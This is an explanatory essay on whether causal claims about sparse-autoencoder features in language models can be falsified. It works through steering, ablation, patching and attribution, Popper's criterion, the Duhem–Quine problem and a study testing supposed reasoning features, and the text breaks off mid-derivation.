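# Falsifiability and replication of causal claims about features in neural network interpretability

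## Features and the experiments that test what they cause

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. For language models, the explanation is often a causal claim about a feature. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers, give it a name such as "refusal", change it while the model runs, and conclude from the altered output that the pattern causes a certain behaviour. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such claims could help engineers debug models, provided that experiments can in principle prove them wrong. They argue that many current claims do not meet this condition. Judging their argument requires knowing what a feature is, how researchers name it, and what each experiment does to the model.

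### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers, for every token. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and it turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can record all of these numbers and overwrite any of them, but it is hard to know what the numbers represent.

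A single neuron, one entry in the list of activations, is the obvious unit to study, but it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An experimenter who silences that neuron disturbs whatever it contributes in all four settings, and so learns little about any one of them.

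Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ is a list of $n$ numbers whose squares sum to one, and the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ measures how far an activation extends along it. A direction usually mixes many neurons. A layer can hold more useful directions than it has neurons, because directions need not be perpendicular. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. Pushing an activation along one direction also shifts it somewhat along every other direction that is not perpendicular to the first.

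Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find it applied to single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit. Here it means a direction, or a unit derived from one, that someone takes to represent a concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Most of the features in this literature come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted the idea from sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s. An SAE has two halves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, define them (in slightly different symbols) with two matrices,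 $E$ and $D$, and two lists of constants, $\mathbf{b}_E$ and $\mathbf{b}_D$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_D.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the $n$ numbers of the activation into $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$; the SAEs in Gemma Scope run from about 16,000 to about a million. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each surviving number $f_i$ by a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of $D$, and adds up the results. Written out, an activation becomes

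$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_D + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

with only a few non-zero terms in the sum and an error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce.

Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries of $\mathbf{f}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the error may rise for each additional entry that is zero. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which is easier to train against than a count. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a $\sigma$ that keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope set an entry to zero when it falls below a threshold learned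 for that entry.

Lieberum and colleagues call each learned direction a latent, to distinguish it from the concepts that the language model may or may not use. The distinction is warranted because the loss has no term for concepts or for the language model's output. Training favours latents that help reconstruct the activations using few latents at a time. It doesn't establish whether a latent matches anything a person would recognise or affects what the model writes. Experiments on latents alone also leave the error term untouched. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, report that this term held 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model.

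### How a latent gets its label

A trained SAE has thousands or millions of latents, identified only by number. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline for labeling them. They run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show a second language model 40 short snippets with the activating tokens marked, and use its description of what the snippets share as the label. A scoring model then receives the label and fresh snippets, and has to pick out the snippets that activate the latent (a test called detection) or judge whether the right tokens are marked (fuzzing). Of the scores they tried, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

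A feature's label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on only the strongest activations were specific but didn't fit weaker ones, while sampling the whole range made some labels too broad to be informative.

A good score means that someone who reads the label can predict from the input text when the latent is active. The score does not measure how the latent affects the model's output, and the evidence suggests that this effect often differs from what the label describes. Paulo and colleagues also wrote labels from the effects of interventions and scored those on how well they described the altered output. Across latents in one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of score had a slight negative correlation. One latent led the model to write words related to reputation, though the texts that activated it had no simple description.

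In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored latents separately on what activates them and how they affect the output. They first applied the model's final output step to each latent's direction and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score is the rise in the probability of a listed token, weighted by rank, when they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In a sample of 100 latents per layer in two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. High input scores clustered in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

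Two latents illustrate the difference between input and output scores. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The output score measures only effects on particular words, so a latent that changed the tone of an answer through many small shifts in wording could score low despite its effect.

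*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the latents whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it. A feature's label is a reasonable source of causal hypotheses, but not a test of them.

### Steering, ablation, patching and attribution

One example is the claim that latent 417, labelled flattery, causes the model to praise bad essays. The latent and all results about it below are fictional, but it resembles a real feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists a "sycophantic praise" feature among the millions extracted from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

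To test the claim, an experimenter needs an endpoint $m$, a quantity to measure after the intervention. It might be a grader's score for how much praise an answer contains. A simpler choice is a logit difference, such as the logit of "excellent" minus the logit of "weak" after the words "This essay is". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference for patching experiments, partly because it can reveal components that suppress the behaviour.

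Steering adds the latent's direction to the activation. The experimenter runs the model up to the SAE's layer, makes the replacement

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{417},$$

lets the remaining layers finish, and reads off $m$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the supposed concept. Researchers often carry this out inside the SAE: they raise $f_{417}$ and decode. Because the decoder is linear, raising $f_{417}$ by $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by exactly $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{417}$. But the reconstruction lacks the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, so anyone who passes it on in place of the original activation has made a second change that has nothing to do with flattery. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoid this by adding the error back. Strength matters too. In the experiments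 of Arad and colleagues, the latent that gave a fluent sentence about hair at one setting gave an unbroken string of "hair hair hair" at a higher one.

Ablation takes the feature away:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - \bigl(f_{417}(\mathbf{x}) - c\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_{417},$$

where $c$ is zero (zero ablation) or the latent's average value over a body of text (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation in general. For an SAE latent it does have one: zero is the value the latent takes on most tokens. It follows that zero ablation does nothing wherever latent 417 is already silent. Steering can force praise out of a model on texts where the latent normally plays no part, while ablation bears on whether the praise that the model already gives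 depends on the latent.

Activation patching replaces a value from one run with the value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one chosen activation with its saved counterpart, and checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts share their language and grammar, so the patch isolates what depends on the landmark; ablation would disturb everything that the activation carries. For latent 417 the pair might be the same bad essay with two requests, one for encouragement (prompt $p$) and one for blunt marking (prompt $q$). Following Marks and colleagues, the effect is

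$$m\bigl(p \mid \mathrm{do}(f_{417} = f_{417}(q))\bigr) - m(p).$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set by hand, in contrast to one that the model computed.

The direction of a patch determines what the experiment tests. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can give different answers. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring one restores the output, but corrupting one does not break it, so an experimenter who only corrupts components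 one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

All three operations need a fresh run of the model for each latent, which is slow when there are millions. Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation from the slope of the endpoint. Treat $m$ as a function of $f_{417}$ alone and draw the tangent at its current value; following the tangent back to zero gives

$$m\bigl(p \mid \mathrm{do}(f_{417} = 0)\bigr) - m(p) \;\approx\; -\,f_{417}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_{417}}.$$

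One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the slopes for every latent at once. This let Dupre la Tour and Mossing search an SAE of roughly two million latents at OpenAI for *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025).

The estimate fails where the curve bends. Suppose praise levels off as the latent grows, with $m = 1 - e^{-f}$, and $f$ is 3. Ablation would lower $m$ by 0.95, but the slope at 3 is only about 0.05, so attribution predicts a fall of 0.15. Marks and colleagues found a similar shortfall in the earliest parts of Pythia-70M and reduced it by averaging the slope over ten points between the two values. Attribution can also miss changes in which latents are active. First-order graphs include only the latents selected before the intervention, and for the TopK SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at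 the Margin* (2026), changes in that selection accounted for most of the change in the latents' values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, recommends using high attribution scores to make a shortlist, then checking the entries by patching or ablation.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

These methods yield evidence of different strengths. Joshi and colleagues classify it using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder, and they argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

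An association is a statement about what occurs together. Latent 417 might be more active when the model praises a bad essay than when it criticises one, so that $\Pr(\text{praise} \mid f_{417})$ differs from $\Pr(\text{praise})$ and the latent helps predict praise. The same association would appear if anxious, polite requests activated the latent and led to praise by some other route. Labels and their detection scores describe only associations.

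A claim about the effect of an intervention compares $\Pr(\text{praise} \mid \mathrm{do}(f_{417} = 0))$ with the rate of praise in the unaltered model over a set of prompts. Steering, ablation and patching provide evidence for such claims. In Joshi and colleagues' example about refusals, a successful intervention shows that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the intervention has identified *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreak attempts.

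A counterfactual claim is about one case that has already happened, such as the claim that the model praised this essay but would not have done so had latent 417 been zero. An average effect does not settle such a claim. If ablation lowers the share of bad essays that receive praise from 80% to 50%, the verdict on any particular essay may or may not have depended on the latent. In Pearl's three-step method, one infers from the observed run the background factors that helped to produce it (in a chatbot, including the random draws that picked each token), sets the latent to its new value, and recomputes the output with those factors held fixed. The first and last steps require a model of what to hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

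Papers often don't make clear which rung of the causal ladder a claim belongs on. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on which rungs they assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attributed the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

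### The parts of the flattery claim

The claim "Latent 417, labelled flattery, causes the model to praise bad essays" has five parts, including a unit and a label. The unit is latent 417, but that number identifies a latent only if the SAE, layer and model are also named, because each SAE has its own dictionary and numbering. The label, flattery, summarizes texts that activate the latent. The label could be wrong even if the causal part of the claim is right. For example, the latent might respond to any warm language and still make the model praise bad essays more.

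The claim that a latent causes a model to praise bad essays doesn't specify an intervention. Adding the latent's direction at five times the latent's usual value tests a different claim from setting the latent to zero, and the first test can succeed where the second fails. The claim also needs a way to measure praise and a rule for which essays count as bad. A higher logit for "excellent" doesn't establish praise, because the model might go on to write "an excellent example of what to avoid".

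The sentence also omits the range of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts in the experiment and may not hold beyond it. The same caution applies to steering and ablation. A test on a hundred short school essays in English supports the claim for similar essays. It would take another experiment to find out whether latent 417 also governs praise for a weak cover letter, or for an essay whose author has asked for harsh criticism.

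## What it takes for a claim about a feature to be falsifiable

Suppose someone claims that latent 417 causes the model to praise bad essays. An experimenter sets the latent to zero on a hundred bad essays, and the model praises them as warmly as before. Someone who believes the claim could reply that another latent took over, that the essays weren't bad enough, or that the latent matters only when the user sounds anxious. The claim as worded is compatible with all of these explanations, so the experiment doesn't refute it. Yet if praise had fallen, the same person would have counted that as support.

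### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper built his theory of science around this difficulty. He thought that Freud and Adler had framed psychoanalysis so that no human behaviour could contradict it. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was improbable under Newtonian physics. Arthur Eddington's measurements in 1919 could have shown Einstein's theory to be wrong. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation is incompatible with it.

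The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of successes can prove a universal law such as the conservation of energy, because the law covers more cases than anyone can check, but one true report of a perpetual motion machine would contradict it. Popper called a report of the form "There is an X at Y" a "basic statement", and the basic statements that contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers. In his terms, a theory that survives a serious attempt to refute it is corroborated but never verified.

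The flattery claim has the opposite logical form. If "causes" means only that some change to the latent, at some strength, on some essays, alters the amount of praise, then one success proves the claim and no number of failures contradicts it. A falsifiable version might say that setting latent 417 to zero lowers the share of essays the model praises by at least 20 percentage points, when the essays are school essays that two teachers have failed. A drop from only 80% to 77% on 400 such essays would count against that claim.

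This result wouldn't refute the claim by logic alone, because the 400 essays might be an unlucky sample. A claim about rates therefore needs a rule for rejecting it, such as rejecting it if the 95% confidence interval for the fall lies wholly below 20 points. Here the interval would run from about −3 to 9 points (treating the two runs as independent samples), so the claim would fail. Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can choose one that the claim will pass.

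A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would contradict it, whether or not anyone can run the test. An experimenter can steer and ablate latent 417 and get results loosely relevant to the vague version of the claim, but none would contradict it. The 20-point version would be falsifiable even if latent 417 were in a commercial model whose activations no outsider could read.

Falsifiability doesn't make a claim likely to be true. "Setting latent 417 to zero stops all praise of bad essays" is easier to refute than the 20-point version and more likely to be false. Popper preferred such claims because the more a claim rules out, the more information it carries and the less probable it is.

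Vague claims can also be useful. Popper granted that unscientific theories may be enlightening, and the label "flattery" might lead an engineer to a latent worth examining. Ablating that latent might stop the model's flattery even if the label were wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly argues that changing a feature can have the desired effect even when researchers have misread what the feature does in the unmodified model.

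### Saliency maps and selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied Popper's criterion of falsifiability to the study of neural networks. They argued that the field relied on intuitions from pictures and single examples, and that researchers seldom turned those intuitions into hypotheses that could be shown false. They used two popular kinds of method as examples.

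A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an input, usually computed from the slope of the output with respect to each part of the input. If the map highlights a cat's ears, someone might conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos point to an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's parameters with random ones, or trained the network on shuffled labels. Many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information about the network. People find edges salient, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything in the model.

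The maps were also supposed to help people understand the model. In one study they didn't improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images, and a later study found only a weak benefit. These experiments refuted the assumption that the maps depend on what the network has learned. Researchers had published heatmaps for years without testing that assumption.

Leavitt and Morcos also criticise the reliance on selectivity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to one class of input, such as cat faces. Such a neuron may not be responsible for recognising cats. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better to new data, and sometimes worse. When other researchers ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a text model, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well.

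The evidence is mixed. Ablating many neurons together suggested that selectivity helps a little, and in one study of language models, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing others. But ablation removes a neuron from a network that trained with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks largely managed without selective neurons, and some performed better.

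An SAE latent's label and a neuron's selectivity both summarise the inputs that activate the unit, so they rest on the same kind of evidence. The criticism of neuron selectivity therefore also applies to latent 417 as long as its label is the only evidence about it.

### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate falsifiability with four versions of one idea. The very weak version is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". The word "foundation" makes this untestable, because nobody can say what we would observe if the claim were false. The word "central" causes the same problem in "Latent 417 is central to the model's flattery".

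The weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This prediction could fail, because there might be none. But some selective neurons could turn up by chance, the hypothesis doesn't specify how many to expect by chance, and they might exist without doing anything important. The prediction is even weaker for SAEs, because in a dictionary of a million latents, at least one will almost certainly be more active on flattering text than on other text.

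The average version of the claim replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an intervention and an endpoint. If selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. But a drop of any size, on any images, would satisfy this prediction, and ablating arbitrary neurons might also cause one.

In the strong version, ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos add the competing hypothesis that the network relies more on directions that run across many neurons. In that case, silencing a curve direction should lower accuracy more than silencing single neurons, so the comparison favours one account or the other. A strong claim about latent 417 would similarly predict that ablation lowers praise most on the essays where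 the latent is most active. It would also include a rival, such as a latent for encouraging words in general, whose ablation should lower praise less.

Both experiments in this version remove something, so they test only necessity. The version therefore doesn't quite separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos write that it does. A test of sufficiency would add the curve signal to an image without curves.

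### The argument of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues apply this standard to debugging. An engineer who edits a feature to remove a fault assumes that the feature produces the fault, so Lee and colleagues start from the premise that targeted tests or interventions must be able to prove the explanation wrong. They also adopt Leavitt and Morcos's premise that heatmaps and pictures of components mostly redescribe behaviour, while causal methods generate predictions about what an intervention will do. They judge hypotheses from causal work to be weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is an improvement over heatmaps and pictures.

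They then argue that the features themselves undo much of the improvement. Many features are non-specific, so intervening on one alters several behaviours. They are also inconsistent, because the same intervention doesn't reliably produce the same shift on similar inputs. And they leave explanations underdetermined, because several features can appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. One neuron can also fit two labels, such as "doctor" and "male" in their example. They conclude that the analogy with debugging fails because the feature behaves less like a stable component than like a direction correlated with the behaviour. They would require a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

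Non-specific and inconsistent features make many claims false, but that alone does not make the claims unfalsifiable. If someone claims that a feature affects only refusals, and an experimenter finds that it also affects grammar, then the claim was falsifiable and is false. Likewise, a steering vector that fails on a third of the inputs refutes the claim that it works on all of them. In both cases the method has succeeded, because an experiment has exposed a false claim.

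The defects make claims unfalsifiable when researchers don't address them. If a claim doesn't specify which behaviours should stay the same, no side effect counts against it. If it doesn't specify the range of inputs it covers, its defenders can treat every failure as an exception. If it doesn't name a rival feature, finding another feature that works equally well doesn't contradict it. On this reading, Lee and colleagues are right about much current practice, but researchers can partly fix the problem by including these details in their claims, without waiting for better features.

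Their paper ends by rating four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictiveness. A method is reproducible if it identifies the same mechanisms across runs and under small perturbations, and predictive if researchers can use its claims to forecast how the model will behave in new conditions.

| Family of methods | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
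| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that experts have specified, such as signs of joint damage in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. An expert can change one concept and see whether the answer changes as it should, which makes claims about the concepts easy to test. However, experts must supply the concepts, and these don't transfer easily to other tasks. Attention weights record how much each token draws on every other token. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a concept from the activations.

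No family gets a "yes" in all three columns. But Lee and colleagues give no scoring rule, and falsifiability is a property of individual claims, so it is odd to rate a whole family on it. Attention gets a "no" for falsifiability, yet someone could claim that a model repeats a name by attending to its first occurrence, and predict that the model will get the name wrong when an experimenter blocks that attention. The "maybe" for SAEs is easier to defend, since falsifiability depends on the claim.

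### What a failed test refutes

Even a precise claim never faces an experiment alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis $H$ yields a prediction $O$ only together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about instruments and conditions:

$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O .$$

If $O$ doesn't happen, we can deduce that at least one item in the bracket is false, but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's own example. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment indicated the reverse. Duhem argued that the experiment showed only that the group of propositions behind the prediction contained a mistake, which might have been in an assumption about how water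 acts on the particles.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge in the 1950s, and the problem is now named after both men. He argued that anyone can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes to their other beliefs, if necessary by dismissing a conflicting observation as a hallucination. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that Quine had shown only that such a response is logically possible, not that it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as incomplete, because Quine regarded the rules of good reasoning as further beliefs open to revision. But two people arguing over a steering test will normally share those rules, so they can use Laudan's distinction between possible and reasonable responses.

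Suppose steering with latent 417 fails to increase praise. The experimenter could blame the strength, the layer, the SAE, the label, or the grader that scores the answers. Some of these replies are good science. Popper accepted that in practice one contrary result is never enough to refute a theory, since measurements go wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet, Vulcan, between it and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

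Both rescues were legitimate, including the one that failed, because each made a new prediction that astronomers could check independently of the orbit it was meant to explain. Popper objected that the Marxists of his time had added assumptions solely to make failed predictions fit the facts, and a rescue that does only this leaves the claim untestable.

This standard separates legitimate excuses for latent 417 from empty ones. "The strength was too low" is legitimate if it comes with a prediction, for instance that praise will rise steadily with strength on a new set of essays before the text breaks down. It is empty if the experimenter raises $\alpha$ until the score moves and stops there. "The grader missed the praise" is legitimate if human readers find more praise in the steered model's answers without knowing which answers are steered.

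Latent 417 exists only in one SAE at one layer, so blaming the layer or the SAE replaces the claim with one about a different latent, which needs its own test. Relabeling the latent also changes the claim. If the latent "really" represents warm language, it should be active on letters of condolence, and ablating it should make the model's own condolences colder. An experimenter can test both predictions, but adopting the new label means giving up the original claim about flattery.

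Each rescue also adds another chance of succeeding by luck. Trying twenty strengths at each of five layers makes 100 tests. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. Neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Leavitt and Morcos use a term from psychology, "researcher degrees of freedom", for the many choices about data and analysis that let a researcher arrive at a positive result without meaning to. The usual protection is to choose the strength and layer on one set of essays and run the test on another.

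### A claim that could fail, and did

Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning. They typically compare a model's activations on chains of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps, with its activations on ordinary prose or direct answers, and pick out the latents that are much more active on the reasoning text. But chains of thought also differ in vocabulary, with many instances of "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the claim that such latents track reasoning falsifiable.

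They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria. Reasoning specificity means that it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. Non-spurious correlation means that it doesn't activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". Semantic invariance means that its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. For each criterion, it is clear what result would show that a feature fails it.

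#### Selecting the candidates

Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections, one of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens. For each latent $i$ they recorded its highest activation in each piece and compared the averages:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}} .$$

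This is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In each configuration (a combination of model, layer and collection), they kept the 100 latents with the highest values, and the average of those values ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations. Selecting the candidates this way guaranteed that they met the criterion of specificity.

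There were 22 configurations in all. The 14 main ones used three layers from each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer from a distilled DeepSeek model. Six more used Llama 3.1 and two Gemma 2 models, and the last two repeated one configuration with other ways of ranking the latents.

#### Inserting tokens

For every candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, for example by putting three tokens at the front, and measured the increase in activation as another Cohen's $d$. They tried eight insertion methods and classified each candidate by the one that worked best. In the main configurations, 45–90% of the candidates showed a statistically significant increase with $d$ of at least 0.2, and across all 22 configurations the range was 43–96%.

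Classifying by the best of eight attempts favours positive results, but chance explains little of the finding. With 500 pieces of text in each group, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.06, so a latent with no real response would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 in any of eight attempts. The low threshold matters more. Counting only large effects gives a range of 23–66% in the main configurations and 1–2% in the smaller Gemma 2 model.

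Ma and colleagues also give the activation levels behind the effect sizes for one configuration. Inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, about half the 144 for reasoning text. A few very active latents probably explain why the averages match so closely, and for a typical latent the tokens reproduced only part of the response.

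#### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues took up to 20 latents from each configuration that didn't respond to inserted tokens, and used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to try to refute the claim that these latents detect reasoning. Given each latent's top tokens and examples, the model proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote ordinary text containing that pattern, and paraphrases of reasoning text that avoided it. The ordinary text counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to more than half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model produced five candidates of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid ones of each.

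One latent in the smaller Gemma 3 model was active on text such as "First, I should consider the importance of consistency". It was also active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee, which described no reasoning but used the words "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". It was inactive on a plain solution to a subtraction problem about stickers. Gemini's interpretation was that the latent responded to a style of first-person writing dense with adverbs and words like "first" and "next".

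None of the 248 latents in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 from the three additional models. Under these criteria, the claim that the selected latents track reasoning failed in every configuration and model Ma and colleagues tested.

#### How strict the criteria are

The search is a strict test. Gemini could write up to 50 candidates of each kind over ten rounds, and the search ended once it had three successes of each kind. A latent could therefore respond correctly to 94% of the candidates and still meet the stopping rule. Few searches ran that long. Ma and colleagues report statistics for 153 latents, and three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, so Gemini found its three successes of each kind among at most ten candidates of that kind. The lack of a positive control is a more serious problem. Running the same search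 on latents with a well-established meaning, such as one for a particular programming language, would show how often it rejects a good feature.

As Duhem would expect, the verdicts also depend on auxiliary assumptions. One is that the paraphrases preserve the reasoning. The sticker problem arguably does, since it still subtracts 4 from 7. Another paraphrase for the same latent begins "Healthcare benefits significantly from machine learning integration" and then lists applications. It reads like a summary with the planning removed, so a latent for planning should not activate on it. Gemini also made the final classification after weighing all the evidence, which left more to judgement than a fixed count would have.

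The tests also concern the text a model reads, not the computation it performs, and a model may do little reasoning while it reads someone else's worked solution. Because Ma and colleagues changed the text and measured the latent's activation, the insertion tests and paraphrases are evidence about what activates the latent, and hence about its label, but not about what the latent causes. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations and take to stand for reasoning alone. The results do not rule out that a latent responds to both a cue word and some aspect of reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many latents.

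#### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cue words. They model the activation on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. They take $\mathbf{g}$ to be random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to one another and to $\mathbf{v}_1$, with an expected squared length of 1. They then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions, and find the latent values $\mathbf{z}$ that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values.

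Since the directions are perpendicular, each latent can be solved separately. The best value is the activation's component along that direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the component is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue therefore keeps $a - \lambda/2$ whenever $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The components of the varying part have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as $k$ grows while the threshold stays put, so more and more of them become zero. The theorem bounds what survives:

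$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

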